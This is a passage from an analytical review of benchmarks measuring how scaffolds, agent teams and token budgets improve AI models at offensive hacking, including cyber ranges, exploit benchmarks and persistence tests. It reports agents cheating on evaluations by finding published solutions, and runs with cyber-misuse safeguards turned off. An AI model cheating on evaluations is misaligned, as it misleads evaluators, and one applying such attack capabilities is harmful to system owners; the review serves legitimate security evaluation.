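Many of the teams and toolkits described so far were built around older models. If a newer model can plan, remember and write its own exploits, a scaffold that once made a large difference may add very little. The evidence is mixed. Newer models can do without some custom tools, and a plain agent can match many older scaffolds. But the best scaffolds still improve strong models a lot, mainly on tasks those models often fail.

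### How to measure a change in the gain

For a given model and set of tasks, the gain from a scaffold is

gain = success(model, scaffold) − success(model, simple agent)

A change in this gain from one model to the next is a statistical interaction. Measuring it requires at least four scores on the same tasks, from an older and a newer model, each tested with and without the scaffold. Most studies have only two of these scores.

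Ratios are a poor way to compare gains across models, because the ratio has to fall as models improve, even if the scaffold is as useful as ever. HPTSA succeeded in 4.3 times as many attempts as a lone agent. Once a lone agent succeeds more than about 23% of the time, no scaffold can match that ratio, because its success rate would have to exceed 100%.

Differences in percentage points have a milder version of the same problem, because a scaffold can't add 33 points to a score of 80%. An alternative is to compare odds, the success rate divided by the failure rate. Ziegler (2026), in *Mythos for Offensive Security*, also argues that odds are often more informative than success rates when comparing hacking agents.

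| Change in success rate | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 43% | 33 points | 4.3 | 6.8 | 37% |
| 80% to 95% | 15 points | 1.2 | 4.75 | 75% |

The ratio makes the second gain look trivial, although it removes three-quarters of the remaining failures.

Suppose a scaffold always multiplies the odds of success by 4.75. It would raise a 5% success rate to 20%, a 30% rate to 67%, an 80% rate to 95% and a 95% rate to 99%. The gains would be 15, 37, 15 and 4 percentage points, even though the scaffold's effect on the odds stays the same. The difference in percentage points matters more to a defender, who cares how many extra attacks succeed. The odds ratio is better for judging whether the scaffold still helps.

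Changes in the gain are also hard to detect because they are calculated from four uncertain scores. With n tasks, success rates near 50% and independent results, the standard error is about 1/√n, or 10 percentage points with 100 tasks and 16 with 40. Running every combination on the same tasks usually reduces the error, but a modest change would still be too small to detect in most of the tests in this field.

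### Newer Claude models without a custom toolkit

The clearest example of a shrinking benefit is the Incalmo toolkit. In 2025, Anthropic credited it with allowing general-purpose models to carry out multistage attacks on networks with dozens of machines. In January 2026, the company reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could succeed on "a minority of the networks" with only a command line and standard open-source tools. The security writer Bruce Schneier quoted the announcement in *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) and said that models were improving faster than he had expected.

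Without the toolkit, Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in two of five trials on the simulated Equifax network. If its true success rate there is 40%, the toolkit could add at most 60 percentage points, but five trials are consistent with a rate anywhere from 5% to 85%. On five of the nine networks Anthropic tested, Sonnet 4.5 still made no meaningful progress without the toolkit, so the gain on those may have been as large as it was for earlier models. Calculating the gain would also require Sonnet 4.5's success rate with the toolkit.

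Sonnet 4.5 did better than Sonnet 3.5 on the Equifax network largely because it had more technical knowledge. Anthropic suggests that Sonnet 3.5 could already reason strategically, because it could direct the attack when the toolkit handled the details, but that it didn't know enough to work alone. Sonnet 4.5 did, at least for a famous flaw from 2017. A model is less likely to have memorised an exploit for an obscure flaw, so a library of exploits could stay useful for longer against obscure flaws.

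Later models have gone further with ordinary tools. Claude Opus 4.6 did so on two of Incalmo's benchmark networks when there were no defenders. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) observed Claude Mythos Preview carrying out multistage attacks on vulnerable networks. These results show that simpler agents are improving, but a toolkit might help the newer models too.

### Differences between competing scaffolds

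Another approach is to run several scaffolds on each generation of models and see whether their scores converge. The scores have converged on one set of programming tasks. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depending on the scaffold, and from 73.2% to 77.6% with Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The odds ratio between the best and worst scaffold also fell, from 2.3 to 1.3, so the convergence isn't just a result of scores approaching 100%. But the first range covers six scaffolds and the second only three, which would tend to make the second narrower anyway.

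In penetration testing, the convergence that Deng and colleagues saw between GPT-4o and GPT-5 seems to have stopped in their later tests with GPT-5.2. The table shows the scores of the same four general-purpose systems on 104 web challenges.

| Base model | Worst system | Best system | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 39% | 12 points | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 40% | 49% | 9 points | 1.4 |
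| GPT-5.2 | 43% | 52% | 9 points | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning | 50% | 61% | 11 points | 1.6 |

With 104 challenges, all of these changes in the spread could be due to chance.

The spread between scaffolds also doesn't measure their gain over a simple agent. If every scaffold added 20 points to the same baseline, the spread would be zero. With GPT-5.2 and extended reasoning, the four older systems scored between 4 points below and 7 points above Deng and colleagues' terminal-only agent. There is no matching score for GPT-4o, so it is unclear how much the systems added with that model.

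Agents with similar average scores can also solve different tasks. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) describes a test of four scaffolds with the same small model on 33 capture-the-flag tasks from Cybench. Working separately, the best scaffold solved 15 tasks and the four solved 17 between them. When the scaffolds could share their findings, they solved 19, including at least two that none had solved alone. Running four scaffolds takes more computing than running one, so repeated attempts with the best scaffold might have closed some of the gap.

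Scaffolds can change how even a strong model works. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study of CORE-Bench, found that Claude Opus 4.5 inspected images directly 3% of the time in one scaffold and 62% in another. An attacker who can try several scaffolds may therefore gain more than the scaffolds' average scores suggest.

### XBOW's results with GPT-5

The best-known argument that stronger models benefit more from a scaffold comes from XBOW, a penetration-testing company. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5 (released in 2025) performed about as well as its predecessor, o3, on capture-the-flag tasks, and neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks unaided. But in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, de Moor and Ziegler (2025) reported that when they put GPT-5 into XBOW's platform, the pass rate on an internal benchmark rose from 55% to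 79%, and the agent hacked nearly twice as many live targets in the same time.

The platform includes tools designed for language models, agents that specialize in different kinds of vulnerability, and a coordinator that assigns their work. The 55% score came from XBOW's previous best agent, which switched between Claude Sonnet and Gemini. In a single run, the GPT-5 agent found 70% of the vulnerabilities that the older agent had found, while the older agent found only 23% of those the GPT-5 agent found.

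The change in the gain can be rewritten as

gain(new) − gain(old) = [change in scaffold score] − [change in simple-agent score]

where each change is the newer model's score minus the older model's. XBOW's benchmark gives 24 points for the first term, and OpenAI's tests suggest roughly zero for the second. On that calculation, the platform's benefit grew by about 24 points. But the two companies used different tasks and compared GPT-5 with different models. GPT-5 in a plain agent might also have beaten Sonnet and Gemini on XBOW's benchmark, in which case the platform's benefit grew less or not at all. XBOW also sells the platform, so it has a clear interest in the result.

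Some independent evidence suggests that plain tests missed part of what GPT-5 could do. The security company Irregular tested the model for OpenAI, and its report, *Evaluating GPT-5's Cybersecurity Capabilities*, describes cases where GPT-5 identified the right approach but didn't pursue it, either because it judged the approach unlikely to work or because it tried simpler ideas that failed. A coordinator that keeps track of promising leads could plausibly prevent some of these failures.

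A scaffold's benefit can also change for reasons mostly unrelated to a model's general ability. De Moor and Ziegler say that early reasoning models did worse than others in XBOW's platform. An agent using DeepSeek R1 reasoned for many minutes before sending a single request to the website, then wrote an elaborate attack in which every address was wrong. GPT-5 explored more readily and could write long, correct sequences of commands. De Moor and Ziegler say they don't know exactly why it suited the platform so well.

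### Other gains with strong models

Deng and colleagues offer a better-controlled comparison because they tested each model with extended reasoning off and on, and turning it on makes the same model stronger. If scaffolds mattered less to stronger models, PentestGPT v2's lead over the best older system should have shrunk with reasoning on.

| Base model | Lead without extended reasoning | Lead with it |
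|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24 points | 24 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 points | 31 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30 points | 25 points |

PentestGPT v2's lead over the simple terminal agent didn't consistently shrink as models improved. With GPT-5.2, it also scored 31 points higher, an odds ratio of 4.8. But the researchers designed both agents and had more reason to tune PentestGPT v2.

Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) reports that scaffolds make a large difference with newer models, though the task was finding flaws in source code rather than attacking systems. Each system searched for 144 known access-control flaws. With only a standard prompt, the best model, Claude Opus 5, found 38.2% of them, while the best result with a specialised scaffold was 72.2%. Semgrep sells one of the scaffolds and acknowledges its interest in the results.

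Semgrep also emphasises that GPT-5.6 Sol found 6.5 times as many flaws with one scaffold as with another. This ratio is misleading because it compares the best scaffold with the worst. Sol found 24.7% of the flaws with the standard prompt, so no scaffold could have improved on that by more than a factor of about four, and the worst scaffold evidently scored below the standard prompt.

The most direct test is outside security. Before running the tests in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) predicted that the choice of scaffold would affect stronger models less. The study ran five models on general-assistant tasks, such as searching the web and reading files, with reasoning mode turned off. One scaffold was a plain agent loop, one wrote a plan before carrying it out, and one was a team with a planner, an actor and a rater. The table shows the difference between each model's best and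 worst scaffold.

| Base model | Easier tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 points | 6 points |

On the easier tasks, the differences among the Claude models shrank, as Starace predicted. But much of Haiku's 25-point difference came from a scaffold that made it write a plan first, which lowered its success rate to about 23%, roughly half its best score. The stronger models may simply have been harder to confuse.

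The results on the harder tasks contradict the prediction that the benefit shrinks as models improve. The team beat the plain loop by 19 points with Haiku, 22 with Sonnet and 28 with Opus. Its advantage was only 6 points with Gemini and 2 with GPT-5.5, and neither was distinguishable from zero. The gain depended more on a model's developer than on its capability.

Teamwork probably did not cause Opus's improvement. The plain loop had an interactive browser, while the team and the scaffold that planned first had a search tool and a text editor. Across both levels of difficulty, the team multiplied Opus's odds of success by about 3.3, and the scaffold that planned first did so by about 3.6. These two had the same tools, so the benefit probably came from the tools or from making a plan. The table leaves out attempts that a software fault disrupted. Counting them as failures halves Opus's improvement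 on the harder tasks to 14 points.

### What stronger models can take over

Deng and colleagues explain the convergence of older scaffolds by distinguishing temporary limits of models from lasting difficulties of the work. Summaries compensated for small context windows, specialised roles for poor instruction-following, and reference documents for a lack of knowledge about security tools. Deng and colleagues expect these weaknesses to fade as models improve, but they expect other problems to last, including planning over ten or more steps, judging how difficult an attack will be, and keeping track of facts outside a crowded context window.

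The Equifax result fits this explanation well, because Sonnet 4.5 itself supplied the knowledge that Incalmo had previously provided. But Deng and colleagues' results suggest that the temporary limits haven't gone away. Adding tool documentation and instructions to the original PentestGPT raised its score on the web challenges from 27% to 38%, apparently with GPT-4o. With GPT-5.2, tools and reference documents still added 14 points to the terminal-only agent's score. The agents and added material differed, so the two gains aren't strictly comparable, but there is no sign that the newer model had stopped benefiting from this kind of help.

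Some tools also give a model information that it can't work out by thinking harder. Ziegler tested Mythos Preview in XBOW's platform on websites whose vulnerabilities were all visible in the source code. Even so, taking away access to the live website reduced the model's performance more than taking away the code. Other models' performance fell even more without the live site, so better reasoning seems to remove some of the need for experiments, but far from all of it.

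### Harder tasks for stronger models

A scaffold's benefit could also move to harder tasks instead of disappearing. This is what should happen if the scaffold keeps multiplying the odds of success by the same amount, R. The gain in percentage points is then largest when the simple agent's success rate is

1 / (1 + √R)

If R is 4.75, the gain is largest on tasks that models solve about 31% of the time. As models improve, they solve harder tasks at that rate, so the largest gains shift to those tasks.

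*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) can help test for this pattern. It gave nine models 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, along with the patch for each flaw, and recorded how far each model got towards a full exploit in three runs of up to 300 turns. In the basic version, the model worked in a simple loop with no help managing its context. In the coached version, the loop sent a reminder if the model hadn't submitted anything for 50 turns, had used 75% of its turns or tried to stop early.

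The table gives the number of flaws on which each model reached a stage, first without coaching and then with it.

| Base model | Triggered the flaw | Gained control inside the engine | Got past the engine's sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 → 21 | 0 → 3 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 → 27 | 12 → 12 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 → 11 | 16 → 8 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
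| GPT-5.5 | 27 → 32 | 13 → 22 | 2 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 → 38 | 35 → 37 | 21 → 27 | 18 → 16 |

Coaching helped Kimi most with triggering the flaw, GPT-5.5 most at the next stage, and Mythos Preview most at the stage after that. We would expect this order if the benefit moves to harder work as models improve, but such patterns are easy to find after seeing the results. Coaching did little for Opus and made Gemini much worse, partly because technical failures that ended Gemini's runs early became about three times as common. Mythos Preview's drop from 18 to 16 full exploits could easily be due to chance.

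The choice of model mattered much more than coaching. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, produced 18 full exploits in the simplest loop, while the eight public models produced none, with or without coaching.

### Simple agents with more built in

The agents that evaluators now treat as simple also do more than they used to. Commercial coding agents can manage a long history and call sub-agents. As Peng and colleagues found, they beat most specialised hacking frameworks with only a short prompt. A small gain over such an agent doesn't show that planning and memory have stopped mattering, because the coding agent may already provide both. The total gain over a basic loop has two parts:

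total gain = (specialised scaffold − coding agent) + (coding agent − basic loop)

The first part can shrink simply because the second has grown.

Lee and Brumley measured the second part for GPT-5.5 by running it in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model gained control inside the engine on 20 flaws, up from 13 and about the same as with coaching. In Codex, it also produced the only full exploit by a public model, on a flaw where it had nearly succeeded in the basic loop. The average cost per run fell from $51 to $10. Lee and Brumley conclude that the coding agent mainly saves time and money, but an attacker on a fixed budget could make about five times as many attempts.

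Other large tests use only coding agents. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 898 real vulnerabilities, each with an input that triggered it, and two hours to turn each into a working attack. In Codex, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 54 and GPT-5.5 on 120. In Claude Code, Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15 and Mythos Preview on 157. Results improved greatly between models within each coding agent, but without runs in a basic loop for comparison, they don't show whether the coding agent's contribution rose or fell.

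A changing baseline can't explain all of the older frameworks' lost advantage. Deng and colleagues' terminal-only agent kept up with those frameworks even though it had no planner, sub-agents or outside memory, and dropped the oldest parts of its history as the context filled. PentestGPT v2 greatly outperformed that same basic agent, so a newer scaffold could still add a great deal to a model that gained little from the older ones.

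## Tests on simulated networks of many computers

Most of the tests so far used a single website or program. On cyber ranges, which simulate whole networks, the largest gains have come from newer models and bigger token budgets. Very few studies have run a team and a lone agent on the same range, and they found no clear advantage for the team. Any benefit of a team should be easier to see on a range than on a single target, because attacking a whole network takes hours and can fill an agent's context many times over.

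### What ranges test and how evaluators score them

A capture-the-flag task usually ends when the agent exploits one or two flaws, but on a simulated network that is often only the first step. The agent has to keep track of which machines it controls and what it found on each, choose what to attack next, and recover when a connection drops. It may also need to try a password from one machine on another, hours after finding it.

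*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai et al., 2026) describes an attack that none of the tested systems completed. The agent had to break into a company's internal wiki, find passwords there that led to the company's code store, read the source code of another application and discover a new flaw in it. The agents broke into the wiki but didn't search it systematically, so they never reached the code store.

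Evaluators can count only complete attacks, or they can give partial credit for steps completed, machines controlled or flags captured. Partial credit is useful when no model finishes, but it can mislead because some steps are much harder than others. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), AISI reported a run that completed 22 of 32 steps, or 69%. A human expert would need about 6 hours for those steps and 14 hours for the whole attack, so the agent completed about 43% of the attack when measured by expert time.

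Irregular, the security company that tested GPT-5 for OpenAI, has proposed a way to account for unequal steps. In Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, each step gets a score for how hard it would be for a person, usually from 0 to 10. The score for a scenario with n steps is then

total = P/5 + ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1))

where s₁ to sₙ are the step scores and P is the difficulty of planning and coordinating the whole operation. Two steps that each score 3.0 combine to 3.7, so the hardest steps mostly determine the total. Planning can add up to two points, about as much as replacing one hard step with seven equally hard ones. If that estimate is right, planning matters a lot in long operations, but even a perfect planner won't get an agent past a step it can't do.

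### AISI's first two ranges

AISI's main range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack on it has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. The other range, Cooling Tower, involves a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. In both, the agent starts with access to the network.

AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per attempt, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 with GPT-4o to 9.8 with Claude Opus 4.6. Progress was much slower on Cooling Tower, where the newest models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps and never completed more than three.

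Increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of completed steps, with no sign of a plateau. An attacker can get this benefit by spending more money, without any technical skill.

Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million, so each doubling of tokens added just under two steps. If that trend continued, Opus 4.6 would need several hundred times more than 100 million tokens to average all 32 steps. The trend might end long before then, because extra tokens may not help with a step that the model lacks the skills to complete.

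In its posts on Claude Mythos Preview and on open-weight models, AISI doesn't specify which scaffold it used for the ranges. It says that it used a simple one for its separate suite of short tasks. The range results seem to show what longer effort can achieve without an elaborate system around the model. They don't show what a team of agents would have added, because the published comparisons are between models and budgets.

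### The first complete attacks

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it did so in 3 of 10 attempts, with 100 million tokens per attempt, and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The three complete attempts account for 96 of the roughly 220 total steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

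The failures also seem to have come late in the attack. Failed attempts stopped after 18 steps on average, whereas a 30% completion rate would put that average at about 12 if every step were equally likely to end an attempt. The later steps were probably harder, which also fits AISI's estimates of how long a human would take, but seven failures are too few to be sure.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon completed the range too. AISI first reported 2 successes in 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later gave the figure as 3 in 10. It also reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

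Two equally good models would differ by three or more successes on The Last Ones about a quarter of the time, so the rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement. Completing Cooling Tower is better evidence, because no model had done it before. The earlier version of Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary computers in that range, so its failure was little evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment.

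AISI found that performance was still improving at 100 million tokens and recent models benefited disproportionately from larger budgets. Comparing a team and a lone agent at a single token budget is therefore even more likely to mislead.

### Open-weight models

Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, so its developer can't monitor how people use it or withdraw it. In the summer of 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two of the strongest open-weight models on The Last Ones and published the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also about seven months older.

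GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that such a stall could mean the model lacked a particular hacking skill or couldn't sustain a long operation. A planner might help with the second problem but probably not the first. Giving the model the answer to step 11 and letting it continue would help show which problem it had.

Lower costs could make open-weight models attractive even when they are less capable. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated runs would help if DeepSeek's failures were mostly due to chance, but not if every run stopped at the same obstacle.

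AISI has few ranges, so it treats the range results as weaker evidence than its short tasks, where GLM-5.2 was only about four months behind. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models. Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, still trailed the leading closed US models in a joint British and American assessment listed in *Updates on AISI's work*.

### Zero Energy

By December 2026, the strongest models had also solved a much harder range, Zero Energy, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) built in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route to the goal. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, reached the goal in every run they completed, but GPT-5.6 Sol never did. All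 three ran with their safeguards against cyber misuse turned off.

*Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. However, a setup error gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching the network.

The designers of earlier ranges had arranged vulnerabilities into a chain that they knew would work. Zero Energy had no planted route, so the models had to find routes that its designers hadn't intended. Twelve successes in 12 attempts would be very unlikely if the true success rate were much below 75%.

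This range is now of almost no use for measuring how much a better scaffold would help the strongest models. It could still be useful for testing scaffolds with GPT-5.6 Sol, because solving the range even occasionally would be a clear improvement for that model.

### Depth, size and information

AISI's results come from a handful of networks, so they can't show which features make a network difficult. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 1,148 automatically generated simulated networks. Its system started with 239 real vulnerabilities that an agent had successfully exploited. It recorded what each attack required and what access it provided, then joined compatible attacks into chains across three machines. It kept a network only if an agent with instructions for each exploit could complete the whole chain.

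Each of the 287 chains appears in four networks, with about 7, 12, 31 or 50 visible machines. Agents had one attempt at each network, limited to 300 turns and one hour. The researchers varied how much the agents knew at the start. Some received only the entry address and the goal, and others also got a map of the network. Agents with full information also got the target services, the vulnerability on each and any passwords they needed, but no ready-made exploits.

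| Base model | Broke into first machine, full information | Completed attack, full information | Completed attack, map only | Completed attack, address only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 20.1% | 15.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 14.9% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 11.7% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 6.6% | 4.5% |

Jiang and colleagues emphasise that 24.5% to 47.0% of the runs that broke into the first machine failed to complete the attack. But for every model, more runs failed at the first machine than at the other two combined. Kimi K3 broke into the first machine 74% of the time, then succeeded at each later machine about 87% of the time. The later rate is higher partly because runs on the hardest chains had already failed. Still, these results show no sign that agents get worse as an attack goes on, at least over three machines.

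Information made a much bigger difference. In a separate set of runs with Kimi K3, about three-quarters of the attempts that got into the first machine went on to finish when the agent had full information, compared with about a third when it had only the entry address. The hardest part after entry therefore seems to be working out where to go next and what flaw to use, though the full information also included passwords, which would have helped. A map alone helped little, which suggests that a planner that knows the network's layout still needs to know the weaknesses of the machines on it.

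Success rates were only about 10 percentage points lower on the largest networks than on the smallest, but agents made 51% to 74% more tool calls and took 71% to 84% longer. With three of the four models, the median run on the largest networks lasted about an hour, so many runs must have reached the time limit. Some of these might have succeeded with more time, or with a team of agents examining machines in parallel, but Jiang and colleagues gave every model the same interface and didn't test teams.

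The method also favours attacks that existing agents can do, because a chain entered the benchmark only if DeepSeek V4-Pro could complete it with instructions. Kimi K3 retried 150 of the chains that DeepSeek had failed and completed 12, so the benchmark leaves out some valid but harder networks. The benchmark also contains only known vulnerabilities, and they are arranged in a straight line, so an agent never has to choose between two workable routes.

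### Decoys and realistic services

*AgentCyberRange* has fewer ranges (eight), but they are more varied. They contain 156 machines, of which 113 are decoys. Agents had up to 500 steps and two hours to take over as many of the other machines as possible.

GPT-5.5 in Codex achieved 31.7% of its targets on average, and 43.9% in at least one of three attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code came second with an average of 15.0%, but that excludes 12 attempts it abandoned for safety reasons. Specific hints about the vulnerabilities raised GPT-5.5's average to 46.3%. As in *RangeFactory*, a map of the network made less difference than the hints for several of the agents.

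These percentages measure partial progress, not complete attacks. The best agents took over nearly everything in some ranges and got no further than the entry point in others. In one of its better runs, GPT-5.5 found an administrator's password in a database, used it on a machine in a second part of the network, and then reached a third. It failed at the last stage because it couldn't find another password.

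The agents had a standard set of attack tools but mostly wrote their own commands and scripts. On one machine, GPT-5.5 tried a ready-made exploit from the Metasploit framework and failed. In another attempt, it wrote its own exploit and got in. This single case shows that a capable model can sometimes write its own replacement for a tool that doesn't work. The agents' more common problem was wasting time on decoys, which a tool for running exploits wouldn't solve.

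### Keeping access

An attacker can lose access to a compromised machine when it restarts or someone changes a password. *CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could keep access after such setbacks. Each agent started with limited access to a compromised machine. After the agent finished, the evaluators revoked its original login, stopped processes or restarted the system, then checked whether it still had access.

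The benchmark has 203 tasks on single machines and an extension of 65 tasks on several machines. In the extension, the agent enters through one machine but has to set up lasting access on others that it can't reach directly. It may have to use a series of short-lived passwords in the right order and configure each target differently. This is closer to a real intrusion than the single-machine tasks are. Sub-agents could do some of the work, but the strict order would limit how much they could do at once.

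Five models running in a basic agent loop each solved between 27.6% and 42.4% of the single-machine tasks, where a task counted as solved if any of three attempts worked. The biggest drop came between writing a valid configuration file and getting the operating system to use it. GLM-5.2, for example, wrote a valid file in 58.6% of tasks and also got the system to use it in 43.3%.

Switching to a commercial coding agent helped little. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 86 of 203 tasks in the basic loop and 81 of 181 in Codex. The second score leaves out 22 tasks that Codex's safety rules blocked in every attempt. If those count as failures, Codex did slightly worse than the basic loop. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 82 tasks in the basic loop and 86 in Claude Code, where safety rules blocked six tasks.

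### Teams compared with one long effort

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, who also tested AI defenders on Incalmo's networks, made the most direct comparison of teams and lone agents on a simulated network. They used Dante, a commercial training network with 15 machines and 27 flags, and limited each run to about eight hours. The lone agent had direct access to the tools. In both team designs, a main agent decided how many other agents to create. These agents worked separately in one design and could communicate in the other.

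With Claude Opus 4.6, each of the three designs captured 14 flags. The team whose agents could communicate submitted 19, but the researchers rejected five because an agent had found published solutions online. With the older Opus 4.5, the lone agent captured eight flags and the team of separate agents captured six. Technical faults ended most of the lone agent's ten runs early, so that small difference is hard to interpret.

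These are the best results for each design, not averages, so a modest advantage for teams could easily have gone unnoticed. But the eight-hour limit should have favoured teams, since several agents working in parallel can do more in that time than one. The identical scores suggest that something other than the amount of parallel work limited the agents. Moving from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 added six flags to the lone agent's best score, although the faults probably account for some of that gain.

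Other studies compared specialised systems with general ones, rather than teams with lone agents. *AEGIS* (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested two existing agents on a 46-machine network built for a large cyber defence exercise in Singapore. The agents were Cochise, which specialises in attacks across several machines, and OpenHands, a general coding agent. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had three runs of 2 to 5.5 hours.

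OpenHands got into the network in all three runs, while Cochise never did. Cochise rejected possible exploits without trying them because the software's version number didn't seem to match. OpenHands used two ready-made exploits from Metasploit, but its connection to the compromised machine failed eight times across the three runs. Each time, it repeated the exploit instead of setting up a more stable connection. Neither agent moved on to another machine.

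Each agent had only three runs, so this is only suggestive evidence that the general agent was better. Tung and colleagues blame the agents' failures on poor judgement, such as assuming that an exploit wouldn't work or failing to prepare for a dropped connection. They think lost context may no longer be the main problem, because both agents kept track of what they had found during reconnaissance. A second agent could catch some of these mistakes, but so could a standing instruction or a tool that keeps connections open, as Incalmo's does.

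Tung and colleagues then built AEGIS to plan attacks for training exercises. AEGIS has administrator access to the network and tests each exploit separately before searching for a complete route. It cut the time to develop a scenario from months to days, but its success isn't comparable with that of an attacker who has to discover the network from outside.

Liu and colleagues also tried PentestGPT v2, the agent with difficulty scores and external memory, on the hard cases that no other system had solved. It failed too, with the same tools and budget as the others. It did basic reconnaissance but didn't search systematically for passwords or connect its partial successes. This is some evidence against the idea that a better search method and memory are enough. But a test on only these cases can't show whether PentestGPT v2 would do better than the other systems on average.

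Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* could eventually provide a better test. It scores models on single tasks, on one branch of an attack and on full campaigns with several possible routes. Irregular records when a model chooses the wrong branch or loses track of the state of the network, which are the mistakes a planner should prevent. However, Irregular says the benchmark doesn't yet properly cover several models coordinating an attack. Irregular also keeps the scenarios private, which protects them from memorisation but makes it harder for other researchers to test their own teams of agents on them.

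There is much stronger evidence that running one agent for longer helps than that using a team does. AISI has shown repeatedly that the same model gets further with more tokens, but no range study has shown that a team gets further than a lone agent with the same resources. Teams may still help on large networks when an attacker is short of time, because separate agents can examine many machines at once.

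### Defenders and other limits

AISI's first two ranges have no active defenders, and there is no penalty for setting off an alert, so AISI says it can't be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Zero Energy has better security controls, but it also had nobody to notice the attack and respond.

Starting with access to the network also removes a difficult stage. On the *RangeFactory* networks, more attempts failed at breaking into the first machine than at all later stages combined, and Cochise never got past that stage on the Singapore network. A model that completes an AISI range half the time would probably succeed less often if it had to start from outside the network, unless the attacker bought a stolen password.

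Some of the simulated networks in *AgentCyberRange* include antivirus software, fake services that reveal intruders, or an AI agent that watches for suspicious activity. When antivirus software deleted an agent's malicious file, the agent could often change the file and regain access. But the agents also repeatedly set off the fake services and left warnings in the logs. A team would probably be easier to notice than a single agent if several of its members scanned at once.

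Fixed security controls greatly reduced the models' success in *CyberPersistBench*. On 128 tasks with protections such as signature checks and restrictions on what programs can do, the five models succeeded on only 5.5% to 13.3%. The unprotected results come from a larger set of tasks, so the two ranges aren't strictly comparable, but the difference in tasks probably doesn't explain such a large drop.

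Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also tested AI defenders on two professional training networks, using a team of Opus 4.6 agents as the attacker. On a military intelligence network, the team took over all 16 machines when nothing defended them and none when Opus 4.6 did. On a company network of about 20 machines, the same defender reduced the number of compromised machines by 45% and slowed the attack threefold.

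A smaller defending model noticed the attack on the company network ten times faster than Opus 4.6 did but failed to stop it. It didn't change the stolen passwords and locked itself out of the system. The attackers gained control of 11 of the 13 machines, the same number as without a defender. All the defenders had administrator passwords and a 30-minute head start, so they would probably do worse in a network that attackers had already entered unnoticed.

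Agents can also pass a test without doing the intended work. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Such cheating could easily distort a comparison. Solutions to Dante have been published, and if the researchers hadn't checked the logs, the team would have appeared to beat the lone agent by five flags.

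## The DARPA AI Cyber Challenge

From 2023 to 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that combine language models with fuzzers and other conventional tools. In the final, seven systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. Together they found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, including 22 that a plain fuzzer missed. But the ranking depended mostly on which systems kept running and avoided wrong answers.

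### Tasks and scoring

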